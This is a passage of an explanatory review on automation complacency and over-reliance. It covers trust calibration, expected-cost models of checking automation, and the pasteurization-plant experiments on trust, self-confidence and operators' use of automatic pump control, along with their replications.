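# Automation complacency and over-reliance: how perceived accuracy and ease of manual work shape the use and override of automation

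## What trust, delegation and complacency mean

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation calls for, so that people miss its failures or find them late. Over-reliance is broader and means leaving work to automation when doing it by hand, or checking it, would give a better result. Psychologists and engineers have written about both since at least the early 1980s, mostly about pilots, ships' officers and plant operators, whose machines can largely run themselves. They want to know why people in these jobs leave the automation on, watch it or switch it off. That depends a great deal on how accurate people think the automation is, and on how well and how easily they could do the work by hand.

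An operator who has to keep liquid flowing through a pump at the right rate can use an automatic controller or set the rate manually. Several of the best-known experiments use almost exactly this job, in a simulated pasteurization plant. Engineers call such work supervisory control, in which a person sets an automatic process, watches it and takes over when needed. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described process plants where normal running and shut-down may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. The operator then has to step in just when the process is hardest to predict. One of her ironies is therefore that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be.

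The operator at the pump has three choices. The first is to delegate, which means leaving the pump to the controller and doing something else. The second is to delegate and check, which means leaving the controller on but looking at the flow gauge now and then, ready to override. To override is to take over from the automation or, where it only gives advice, to decide against that advice. The third is manual control, with the controller off. Manual control takes effort and attention, checking takes somewhat less of both, and unchecked delegation has no drawback until the controller makes a mistake.

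### From belief to reliance

In everyday speech, an operator who leaves the controller on "trusts" it, and researchers have used the word just as loosely. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed work on trust between people and trust in machines. They found trust defined as an expectation about what someone will do, a willingness to be vulnerable to them, or the state of vulnerability itself. To sort these definitions, they used a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

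The pump operator believes that the controller has kept the flow within limits on nineteen of the last twenty shifts. This and other beliefs give rise to trust, which Lee and See define as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust inclines the operator to form an intention, such as to leave the pump on automatic for the next hour. Reliance is the behaviour itself, actually leaving the controller on and letting it regulate the flow.

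Perceived accuracy is the reliability that the user believes the automation has, and it is one of the beliefs that trust starts from. The machine's actual reliability is the share of occasions on which it performs correctly. Lee and See group the grounds for trust under performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An operator on the first day of the job has no record of performance to go by, but may still trust the controller a good deal because a manual explains its purpose.

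*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) discusses a model by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman that equates trust with the perceived probability that a system will work under given conditions. Whether or not trust is defined this way, Dzindolet and her colleagues doubt that perceived reliability directly predicts use, because a reliability figure means little without something to compare it with. They predict that use depends on the gap between the reliability of the aid and that of manual work, along with effort, rewards and penalties. This seems right. For example, a controller that sets the flow correctly nine times in ten would help an operator who does so eight times in ten, but would be a nuisance to one who always gets it right.

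Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because in Lee and See's account other influences enter at two points. While the operator is forming an intention, workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and self-confidence all matter along with trust. Self-confidence here is a person's expectation of how well they would do the task by hand. If the controller needs ten minutes of setup for a five-minute job, an operator who trusts it completely will still do the job by hand. Curiosity can also have an effect, since people sometimes accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. Practical obstacles can then keep the operator from acting on the intention. The operator may have no time to engage the controller, or may configure it wrongly.

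How people use automation is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust it. An operator may trust a pump's controller but run the pump by hand because they are short of time, or have serious doubts about the controller but leave it on because they have three other alarms to deal with. Lee and See object to defining trust as a behaviour because that would confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload and self-confidence. They also concede that "engaged or disengaged" is a simplification, because real automation often has many modes and people rely on it to varying degrees.

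Reliance also affects trust. An operator who uses the controller sees how it performs and can come to trust it more, while one who has switched it off learns nothing new about it. The strength of this effect depends on the type of automation. Users can judge a system that highlights possible targets on a screen even if they ignore it, but they cannot see how a pump controller would have performed while it was off. If two operators start with slightly different levels of trust in the same machine, one may therefore end up using full automation and the other full manual control. Lee and See suggest this as one explanation for the large individual differences that experimenters keep finding.

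### How well trust fits the automation

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in automation, or its perceived accuracy, and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Perceived accuracy is easier to check than trust because it is on the same scale as true accuracy. For example, an experimenter can compare a belief that the automation is right 95% of the time with a true figure of 80%. A trust rating of six out of seven can't be compared directly with the system's capability, so the experimenter can only check whether ratings rise and fall with reliability.

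Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who trusts controllers almost equally when their reliability runs from 60% to 99% has poor resolution, even if that level of trust suits the average controller. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the pump controller and distrust the heater controller next to it, while one with low functional specificity has the same level of trust in the whole plant. High temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability.

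Good calibration on average can hide poor temporal specificity. Suppose the controller is right 95% of the time in steady running and 55% of the time during start-up, and start-up accounts for a tenth of all occasions. Its overall reliability is 91%. An operator who always expects 91% is correct on average but overestimates the controller's reliability by 36 points during start-up, when checking the gauge would help most. Lee and See also note that trust with low temporal specificity lags behind changes in the machine, which makes reliance unstable.

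### Misuse, disuse, complacency and bias

The usual terms for bad choices about automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Use* means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event is, and operators stop paying attention to the alarms. *Abuse* means that designers or managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance, and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. It can promote both misuse and disuse.

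Lee and See give examples of the two operator errors. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. How much complacency can explain such accidents is disputed. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up part of the benefit. Lee and See stress that people who rely on automation wrongly do so inadvertently, although the word "misuse" suggests blame.

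Dzindolet and colleagues define disuse and misuse by their results. Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would maximise gains or minimise losses, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would do so. Both depend on the alternative, so we cannot say that an operator over-relies on a 90% accurate controller without knowing how well the same operator would do the task by hand and how much effort it would take.

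Complacency concerns checking the automation. An older definition by Wiener, quoted by Dzindolet and colleagues, describes it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Researchers cannot observe this state directly, so they mostly infer it from missed failures or from how rarely people check. Complacency also need not come from temperament. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention.

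Automation bias is closely related to complacency. Mosier and Skitka, who coined the term, used it to describe people relying on automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking and weighing information. Suppose the pump has a fault light. A complacent operator rarely looks at the flow gauge. An operator with automation bias takes the unlit light as proof that the flow is fine, even though the gauge, in plain view, shows a problem. The same bias can lead the operator to shut the pump down when the light comes on, even though every other instrument is normal. Complacency and automation bias overlap because an unlit fault light gives the operator a reason not to check the gauge. Researchers have tended to treat them separately, and Parasuraman and Manzey wrote their review partly to explain both with a single account of attention.

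### The expected cost of each choice

All these terms presuppose a standard of good choice. The simplest one is expected cost, which is the cost of an outcome multiplied by its probability, plus whatever the person spends on effort. Let *a* be the accuracy of the automation, *m* the accuracy of manual work and *L* the cost of an error. Let *e* be the effort of manual work, *k* the cost of a check and *d* the share of automation errors that a check catches. The expected cost per occasion is then:

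- unchecked automation: (1 − *a*) × *L*
- checked automation: *k* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*
- manual control: (1 − *m*) × *L* + *e*

Suppose that each error causes a loss of 10 units and that the automation is 90% accurate. Using it unchecked gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. The operator is 80% accurate by hand and the effort adds 0.5, so manual control gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 = 2.5. Checking the automation adds 0.3 but catches 70% of its errors, which gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 = 0.6. Delegating and checking is the best choice here, and manual control is by far the worst.

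If the automation's accuracy rises to 98%, the expected loss is 0.2 units without checking and 0.36 units with it (0.3 from the check itself and 0.06 from the errors it misses), so checking is no longer worthwhile. If an error causes a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the expected loss is 2.0 units without checking and 0.9 units with it, so checking is worthwhile again.

| Automation accuracy | Cost of an error | Unchecked | Checked | Manual | Cheapest |
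|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 | Checked |
| 98% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.5 | Unchecked |
| 98% | 100 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 20.5 | Checked |

Checking is worthwhile whenever *k* is smaller than (1 − *a*) × *d* × *L*, the expected loss that it prevents. With these numbers, it stops being worthwhile above an accuracy of about 95.7% if *L* is 10, and about 99.6% if *L* is 100. Workload also shifts this threshold, because checking the pump takes attention away from other tasks and so raises *k*. At 90% accuracy and an *L* of 10, a busy operator whose *k* is above 0.7 does better not to check at all.

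Because manual work is tiring, the operator can be better off handing the pump to a controller that is somewhat less accurate than they are. Unchecked automation beats manual control when *a* exceeds *m* − *e*/*L*, which is 75% in the first example. When the loss from an error is 100, the threshold rises to 79.5%, almost the operator's own accuracy, because effort matters little when the stakes are high.

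People choose based on perceived accuracy, however, so they can lose more than they expect. An operator who believes a 90% accurate controller is 98% accurate will leave it unchecked and expect to lose 0.2 per occasion. The real loss is 1.0, against 0.6 with checking. This is over-reliance caused by poor calibration. Another operator puts the same controller at 70% and their own manual accuracy at 97%. They expect to lose 0.8 with manual control and 1.2 with checked automation, so they switch to manual and actually lose 2.5. One of their two errors is overestimating their own accuracy, which information about the controller would not correct. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, list such misjudged values as one of three causes of misuse and disuse. The other two are not realising that both an automatic and a manual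 option are available, and choosing the worse option despite knowing which is better.

The calculation assumes that checking never overturns a correct output, but people do sometimes "correct" a machine that was right. Suppose that the operator wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs, and that each such override costs as much as any other error. With 98% accuracy and an error cost of 100, this adds 4.9 to the cost of checking, for a total of 5.8, so unchecked use is the better choice at 2.0. Slightly more than one wrong override per hundred correct outputs would cancel the benefit of checking. Whether checking is worthwhile therefore depends at least as much on the checker's skill as on the quality of the automation.

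Checking less is not by itself an error, since an operator may be right to check a very reliable controller less often than a poor one, given the effort of checking and the consequences of a missed failure. A missed failure does not prove complacency either, because even the best policy lets some failures through. In the first example, the operator who checks every time still misses three errors in ten. Lee and See report that the psychologist Neville Moray called monitoring *eutactic* when it strikes the best balance between the effort of looking and the probability of failure.

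The same point creates a problem for some measures of misuse. In experiments where students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with an automated detector's help, Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as the students' error rate on trials where the detector was wrong. That is a reasonable measure of how far the detector misled people. But because it leaves out the trials where the detector was right, a student who has no better evidence and sensibly follows a detector that is right nine times in ten will score badly.

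A researcher can call someone complacent only after deciding how much checking would have been right. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, attempted this for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned penalties to the way participants divided their attention and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred higher penalties than the model's recommended strategy. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit well with the idea that growing complacency had made them poor monitors. In this model, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the pump example higher reliability was enough to make checking wasteful. Whether an operator is judged complacent can therefore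 depend on which penalties the researcher includes.

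## Pasteurization plant experiments: perceived competence, trust and use of automatic control

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which students ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant. The students could leave the pump on automatic or control it by hand, and the experimenters could make it go wrong to see whether people who distrust a controller switch it off. Several later theories of trust in machines build on the results, but recent attempts to replicate them have only partly succeeded.

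### How the plant works

Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant to repeat the experiments in a 2020 doctoral thesis at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. In this version, the milk must leave the heater at 70 to 85 °C. A valve sends milk in that range to the output vat, returns cooler milk to the main vat for another pass, and diverts hotter milk, which has burned, to a waste vat.

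The operator's score is the amount of properly pasteurized milk divided by the amount that leaves the main vat, so overheating and underheating both lower it. If 100 litres leave the vat and 10 burn, the score is 90%. If those 10 litres instead return to the vat too cold and are pasteurized on the second pass, 110 litres have left the vat and 100 have reached the output, so the score is about 91%. The operator must also keep roughly 500 litres in the main vat, because the plant shuts down if the vat runs empty.

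Only the pump has an automatic mode, in which a controller matches the pump rate to the flow of milk into the plant. In manual mode, the operator types in a target rate. The operator always runs the heater by hand, adjusting the temperature and flow of the steam that warms the milk. The two jobs affect each other because milk that moves faster has less time to warm up. An operator who leaves the pump on automatic can concentrate on the steam, while one who controls both can also slow the milk when it comes out too cold.

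It would be much harder to learn the same things in a working dairy. Nobody could reasonably feed false readings to the staff, and researchers would struggle to separate distrust of one pump from operators' other reasons for stepping in. In the simulation, students can learn the whole plant in a few training sessions, every operator faces the same faults, and the experimenter knows exactly how accurate the pump is. The drawback is that operators have little to supervise and their mistakes endanger nobody.

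### A theory borrowed from trust between people

The experiments partly tested a theory of trust in machines that Muir had set out in papers of 1987 and 1994. She took half of the theory from the sociologist Bernard Barber, who described trust as a set of expectations. People expect the natural and moral order to persist, others to be competent in their roles, and those with duties towards them to put those duties before their own interests. Barber called this last expectation fiduciary responsibility. Lee explains that for a pump, competence means producing the requested flow rate, and responsibility means maintaining the volume of milk, its job in the plant.

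The other half concerns how trust changes over time, and comes from work by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna on close relationships. In their account, trust in a partner starts from predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith. Muir adapted the three ideas to machines:

- Predictability is the consistency of the machine's actions in a given situation.
- Dependability is the extent to which the operator can rely on the machine as a whole.
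- Faith is the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations that its past behaviour does not cover.

Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to develop in the same order, which is plausible because each step requires more experience than the one before. A new operator can soon see whether the pump does the same thing each time. Deciding that it is dependable takes longer, and an operator who has faith in it will leave it on even when the plant enters a state that is new to both the operator and the pump.

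### What Muir and Moray did and found

According to Lee, the participants in one experiment were graduate students with experience of process control or thermodynamics, and those in the other were graduate students in engineering. Lee's comparison with the original work uses six male engineering students, who trained for at least seven sessions and had to score 80% before the experiment began. They also earned a bonus.

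The experimenters varied the accuracy of the pump's control and its display separately. Each could be exact, have a constant error or have a variable error, which gave nine versions of the plant. In Lee's reconstruction, a constant error adds 10%, and a variable control error is random with a standard deviation of 2% of the target. If an operator sets a target of 20 litres per second on a pump with both constant errors, the pump delivers 22 and the display, which adds another 10%, reads 24.2.

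Separating the errors is useful because a pump that delivers too much milk disturbs the whole plant, while a false display doesn't change the flow and does harm only if the operator acts on the reading.

After working with each plant, the operators rated the pump on scales for overall trust, trust in its response, trust in its display, and each of the qualities in Muir's theory. For dependability, for example, they rated how far they could count on the pump to do its job. The experimenters compared these ratings with how much of the time the pump was on automatic and how many manual adjustments the operator made.

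Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's performance. Trust was highest when the pump responded exactly, lower when it had a constant error, and lowest when the error was variable. The order was the same for the display. According to Lee, operators regained trust once they had learned how a constant error behaved, while a variable error kept trust low. The size of an error therefore mattered less than whether the operator could allow for it. An operator who knows that the pump always delivers 10% too much can get about 100 units by asking for 91, but cannot correct for a random error this way, even a small one.

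Losing trust in a pump because its display is wrong can be reasonable, even when the fault does not affect the output. The operator uses the display to check the pump, so when the display is wrong, a check takes as much effort as before but catches fewer errors. This gives the operator good reason to be less comfortable leaving the pump alone. An operator who sees the wrong flow on the screen may also be unable to tell whether the pump or the display is at fault.

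When one function of an automatic component behaved badly, operators trusted another function of the same component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component or to other systems. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had high functional specificity between components and low specificity within them. This helps designers, because operators who distrust a bad pump may still trust a good heater. However, a trivial display fault can lead some operators to stop using a sound controller in the same component.

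The most important finding for reliance is the high positive correlation between trust and use. Operators used automation they trusted and preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it. However, by Lee's figures, the original operators had the pump on automatic less than 12% of the time, so the correlation comes from people who mostly chose manual control.

Muir and Moray also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise found that operators of a similar plant with three automatic controllers monitored a controller more often if they did not trust it. These results support the idea that high perceived accuracy leads to less checking, but they do not by themselves show complacency.

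Trust developed in the opposite order from the one Muir had expected. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. This is plausible, because a beginner who hasn't yet seen how a pump performs can still trust it for its purpose. Lee and See's three grounds for trust (performance, process and purpose) correspond roughly to predictability, dependability and faith, so the order has had some influence on later theory.

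### Replications in rebuilt plants

In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with students in a reprogrammed plant and found that dependability predicted trust best throughout. Lee's thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Twelve male students at Tsukuba took part in 2018. They practised manual control, switching and automatic control, then chose freely between the modes until they could hold a score above 80% for four runs. This took 8 to 17 sessions. They then worked with all nine plants, for four runs each. Lee excluded the data of three students who let the main vat run empty, which left nine participants.

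*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported two further experiments, one with engineering students like those in the original work. Lee's thesis also has an experiment with engineering students, six women and six men. The thesis draws partly on a manuscript by the same group, so it overlaps with the papers and we should not count them all as separate evidence. The engineering students in the thesis trained less, for an average of 4.5 sessions, and did only one run on each plant. Two crashed the plant, which left ten participants.

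Lee used regression to measure how well operators' ratings of the pump's dependability, its predictability and their faith in it predicted their overall trust. Faith, for example, is a good predictor if the operators who rated the pump high on faith also rated it high on overall trust. In the 2018 group, dependability accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in overall trust at the four times when Lee tested it. Faith accounted for 26% to 69%, and predictability for 42% to 83%.

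Lee also calculated Bayes factors for both groups. A Bayes factor here is how many times more probable the ratings are if a given quality predicts trust than if it does not, so a value near 1 is no evidence either way.

| Group and time | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, first use of automatic control | 1.8 | 182 | 1.9 |
| 2018, first training session | 18.5 | 32.7 | 2.9 |
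| 2018, last training session | 1.2 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
| 2018, plant without errors | 8.0 | 169 | 2.5 |
| Engineering, first use of automatic control | 11.4 | 64.8 | 4.9 |
| Engineering, first training session | 1.2 | 65.2 | 2.1 |
| Engineering, last training session | 44.6 | 8.3 | 50.1 |
| Engineering, plant without errors | 8.6 | 273 | 1.4 |

Faith was the best predictor of trust only once, among the engineering students at the end of training. These students said at that point that they understood the heater, so Lee suggests that people develop faith when they feel they understand the whole plant. Long and colleagues similarly found that dependability predicted trust best at first, and that predictability and faith became stronger predictors later. None of these experiments found that trust begins with faith or, as Muir had originally proposed, with predictability.

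Dependability may predict trust so well simply because asking how far someone can count on a pump to do its job is nearly the same as asking how far they trust it. Rempel and his colleagues thought that dependability was probably what most people mean by trust. The three qualities were also hard to separate. After the first training session in 2018, predictability and faith together accounted for 84% of the variation in trust when Lee left dependability out. The replications are good evidence against the original order, but weaker evidence that dependability is a separate cause of trust. Translation may also have affected the results, since the Tsukuba students answered in Japanese.

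The replications also raise doubts about the role of competence. Responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine plants in the 2018 group, and in seven of nine among the engineering students. But the two questions were similar, and on either wording, people trust a pump that they think works well. Operators rated competence by whether the pump performed its function properly and produced the requested flow, and responsibility by whether it did the task it was designed to do and maintained the volume. In 2018 the correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.97.

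How the operators used the pump may explain part of the difference. In the 2018 group, three people used only manual control and three used only automatic control. Competence was the better predictor for the manual operators, and responsibility was the better predictor for those who used automatic control. Someone who types in a flow rate wants to see that rate, while someone who has delegated the job cares more about whether the vat stays at the right level. With only three people using each mode, this explanation is tentative, but it would mean that perceived accuracy depends on which part of the machine's work the user can see.

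### Errors that people notice and errors that cost points

The replications partly agree with the original on the effect of errors. In 2018, average trust on a scale of 100 fell from 83 with an accurate display to 75 with a variable display error. In the engineering group it fell from about 84 to about 75. But errors in the pump's actual response had no significant overall effect on trust in either group, whereas Muir and Moray found that both kinds of error affected trust.

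A constant control error reduced the engineering students' average score from about 90% to 84%, while display errors made no significant difference to it. Yet the control error had little effect on their trust, and the display errors reduced it. This goes further than the original finding that harmless errors lower trust, because here a harmful error left trust largely intact.

The operators probably did not notice it. Nine of the twelve students in 2018 knew there were errors, but they could not say how control errors differed from display errors. Lee points out that the rebuilt pump ran at about 20 litres per second by default, while a picture of the original screen shows 80, and larger numbers might have made the faults easier to see. A constant error of 10% is 2 litres at the lower rate and 8 at the higher one. A steady excess is also harder to notice than a number that fluctuates. Errors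 can reduce perceived accuracy only if people detect them and attribute them to the right machine. An operator who blames the heater for a fault in the pump will keep trusting the pump.

The engineering students' ratings also support the claim that distrust spreads within a component. When the display had a variable error, their trust in the pump's control fell from 81 to 69, even though the display did not affect how the pump responded. But in the 2018 group, neither kind of error significantly affected the separate ratings of control and display.

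### Why use of automatic control differed so much

The most striking difference between the studies is in how often people used the automatic pump:

| | Original | 2018 replication | Engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the analysis | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Bonus | Yes | No | No |
| Average score | 97.3% | 93.6% | 87.5% |
| Time on automatic | 11.7% | 63.9% | 26.9% |
| Correlation of trust with time on automatic | High | 0.31 | 0.09 |

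Lee suggests that people in 2018 were more used to automation than people in the 1980s, and that the difficulty of manual control may have left the Tsukuba students with little confidence in their own skill. The generational explanation does not account for the difference of 37 percentage points between two groups of students at the same university, within about two years of each other. That difference is more than twice the gap between the engineering students and the original operators.

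The averages also don't show that few operators divided their time between the modes. In the plant without errors, the ten engineering students' average of 30% and its standard deviation are exactly what would result if three students always used automatic control and seven never did. In a group of six, one person switching from manual to automatic control moves the average by 17 points, more than the difference between the original operators and the engineering students.

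Lee reports a test statistic of 50 for the larger gap between the original and the 2018 group, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. But the test's 16 degrees of freedom fit a comparison of nine plant averages from each study, not of individual people. The nine averages from 2018 all lie between 59% and 68% because the same nine people produced every one of them. Treating them as separate observations makes the difference look far more certain than it is. The difference may well be real, but these data cannot show that it has to do with the decade.

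The bonus may matter as much as the date. It makes errors matter more relative to the effort of manual work, so people who think they can beat the controller have a reason to try. Convenience also mattered to the engineering students. After trying automatic control, ten of the eleven whom Lee asked said they would like to use it, for convenience and a good score. Six of the eleven then controlled the plant by hand in the experiment, and four of the five who stayed with automatic control put convenience ahead of performance. Some students who had trained with the pump on automatic tried manual control when the experiment started and failed repeatedly. They went back to automatic because manual control was worse, even though their ratings of trust had fallen very low.

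The link between trust and use was weak compared with what Muir and Moray reported. In 2018, trust had a correlation of 0.31 with time spent on automatic control, accounting for about 10% of the variation. Its correlation with the number of manual adjustments was stronger, at −0.48. Among the engineering students, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

The experiment's design may partly explain the low correlations. Lee warned participants that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective, and a pump that delivers 10% too much will do so whether the operator or the automatic controller sets the target. Distrust of the pump is therefore no reason to switch to manual control, so the low correlations do not refute the idea that people reject a controller they distrust. To test that idea, an experimenter would have to make only the automatic mode worse.

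FORRT, an organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, lists the original study as having one replication, which failed. That is fair for the test of how trust develops, but it does not settle the study's other findings. The Tsukuba experiments did not measure monitoring, so they could not test its inverse relationship with trust. Their questions covered only the pump, so they also could not test whether distrust stays within one component.

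### Small groups, correlations and student operators

The small number of operators is less of a problem for some of these results than for others. Each operator worked with all nine plants, so the experimenters could compare the same person's trust in accurate and false displays, which cancels out general differences between trusting and suspicious people. The experimenters also decided which faults each operator encountered, so a consistent fall in trust after a fault is good evidence that the fault caused it. Six or ten people can be enough to show that such an effect exists, but not to estimate its size among operators in general.

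The evidence on the order in which trust develops is weaker, because that analysis compares people with each other and each person supplies a single data point. Lee calculated that ten operators would give a better than 80% chance of detecting the original link between faith and early trust, but ended up with nine. When the 2018 group first used the automatic pump, faith had a correlation of about 0.67 with overall trust. With nine people, the standard formula gives a range of roughly 0 to 0.9 for the true correlation. The original ranking of the three qualities was never very secure, because it came from even fewer people.

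The correlations between trust and use also don't show which comes first, since using a controller can itself build trust. Lee found some growth of this kind. In 2018, trust in the exactly controlled pump rose from 77.5 after the first run to 81.7 after the fourth. A good score may also make people feel better about everything, including the pump. The 2018 correlation uses 324 ratings, but they come from only nine people, most of whom stuck to one mode. It may therefore reflect differences between people who prefer automatic control and those who don't, more than changes in any one person's trust.

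The students' choices are more informative than those of people new to the task, because by the end of training they had tried both modes and knew roughly what they could achieve in each. But they had a target of 80%, and Lee suspects that this gave them little reason to look for faults once they had reached it. Some did not try very hard to understand the plant. Professional operators know their equipment far better and are responsible for what happens to it, so the same small error might bother them much more, or they might have learned long ago to work around it.

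## Confidence in one's own skill: when operators switch to manual control

Muir and Moray found that operators use the automation they trust. John Lee tracked operators' trust from one run of the plant to the next and found that trust alone could not explain when they switched to manual control. His predictions improved when he also asked operators how confident they were that they could do the job by hand.

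### How trust fell and recovered

John Lee and Moray published the first of these experiments in 1992. Their version of the pasteurization plant had two pumps and a heater, and operators could set each to automatic or manual control. Yang, Schemanske and Searle report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Patton (2023) reports 18 participants in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*.

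Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell steeply at each fault. In his thesis, which covers four experiments, John Lee also found that both transient and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Operators stayed wary for a while after a pump recovered, and a continuous fault kept reducing their trust after the first bad trial.

Other experimenters have also found that operators gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. This can be reasonable. An operator who has seen the pump work on nine runs and fail on one may estimate from those counts that it is 90% reliable. One more success raises the estimate to 10 in 11, or about 91%, while one more failure lowers it to 9 in 11, or about 82%. The failure changes the estimate nine times as much as the success does.

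### The trust transfer function

Lee and Moray described these changes with a formula they called a trust transfer function. In engineering, a transfer function gives the output of a system over time from its inputs, for example the temperature of a vat from the supply of steam. Here the output is trust, and the inputs are the plant's performance and the pump's faults. In a simplified form:

*T*ₜ = *φT*ₜ₋₁ + *bP*ₜ − *cF*ₜ + error

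*T*ₜ is trust on trial *t*, *P*ₜ is how well the plant performed on that trial, and *F*ₜ is the size of any fault. The number *φ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that carries over from the previous trial. The weights *b* and *c* give the effects of performance and faults, and the error is the variation in trust that the formula doesn't account for.

As an invented example, suppose that *φ* is 0.6, a fault lowers trust by 2 points on the trial where it occurs, and the plant's output stays the same. If the fault lasts one trial, trust is 2 points below its usual level on that trial, then 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 points below on the next three. If the fault continues, the loss grows from 2 points to 3.2, then 3.9, and levels off at 5. The same formula can therefore produce both the gradual recovery from a transient fault and the gradual decline under a continuous one.

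In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) interpret the model as showing that only an operator's one or two latest experiences affect trust during work. This is a little too strong, because the effects of older trials fade gradually. The formula needs no record of those trials because the previous trial's trust already reflects them. With a *φ* of 0.6, a fault from three trials ago still has more than a fifth of its original effect.

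Because of the performance term, a good score raises trust in the pump even if the operator earned it by careful work on the heater, and a bad score lowers trust even if the operator was to blame. The formula therefore describes changes in trust whether or not they are justified.

Trust can also fail to follow an automated aid's reliability. In a recent experiment, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants got immediate feedback on their performance with an aid whose reliability changed from block to block. The aid's initial reliability affected their trust, but trust then declined in both groups and did not follow the later changes. Participants' scores did follow the aid's reliability.

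### Why trust was not enough

Trust alone does not seem to explain when operators in the 1992 experiment switched to manual control. If it did, they would have switched after each fault and gone back to automatic as their trust recovered. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use of automation in the experiment (−0.23, −0.18 and −0.17), presumably one for each controller. If anything, people who trusted the automation more used it slightly less. With 18 people, a correlation of −0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.3, so there may be no negative relationship, but a strong positive one is unlikely.

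This result is more typical than Muir and Moray's. The weighted average in Patton's collection of published correlations between trust and reliance is about 0.15, so differences in trust account for roughly 2% of the variation in reliance between people. The collection lists Muir and Moray's two experiments, with six operators each, at −0.16 and 0.71, so only one of them had a strong positive link.

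However, such correlations compare different operators. An operator who rates everything highly may trust the pump more than a colleague does but use its controller less, because they also rate their own skill more highly. Each operator could still use the controller more when they trust the pump more.

A better explanation may be that faults lower operators' confidence in manual control as well as their trust in the automation. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of automation in real-world use, notes that people in the pasteurization experiments turned to automatic control when conditions became too hard to manage by hand, which happened during faults. The automation was then unreliable but still useful. A faulty pump disturbs the whole plant, and an operator who is struggling to keep the milk at the right temperature may have no attention left for setting flow rates.

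### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray therefore proposed that operators weigh their trust in the automatic controller against their self-confidence. They tested this idea in the thesis's second experiment, which they published in 1994. Operators again ran the plant with its three controllers, but now rated both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their manual control. Faults could affect either automatic or manual control, so the experimenters could worsen one without changing the other.

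They found that people tend to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence is higher. This became the best-known rule in the field. The choice depends on the difference between the two ratings, so an operator who rates their trust in the pump at 6 out of 10 may leave it on automatic if their self-confidence is 4 and take over if it is 8.

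People do not switch abruptly at the point where the ratings are equal, so Lee and Moray described the choice with a logit curve. This is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If *D* is trust minus self-confidence, the probability of choosing automatic control is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*g* + *hD*))

*h* sets how steep the curve is, and *g* shifts it towards one mode or the other. With *g* at 0 and *h* at 1, an operator whose two ratings are equal has a 50% chance of using automatic control. If the operator rates trust one point higher, the chance rises to 73%, and at four points higher it is 98%. A one-point change therefore affects an undecided operator much more than one with a clear preference.

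With the same invented values, the rule gives the following results for an operator who starts with slightly more trust than self-confidence:

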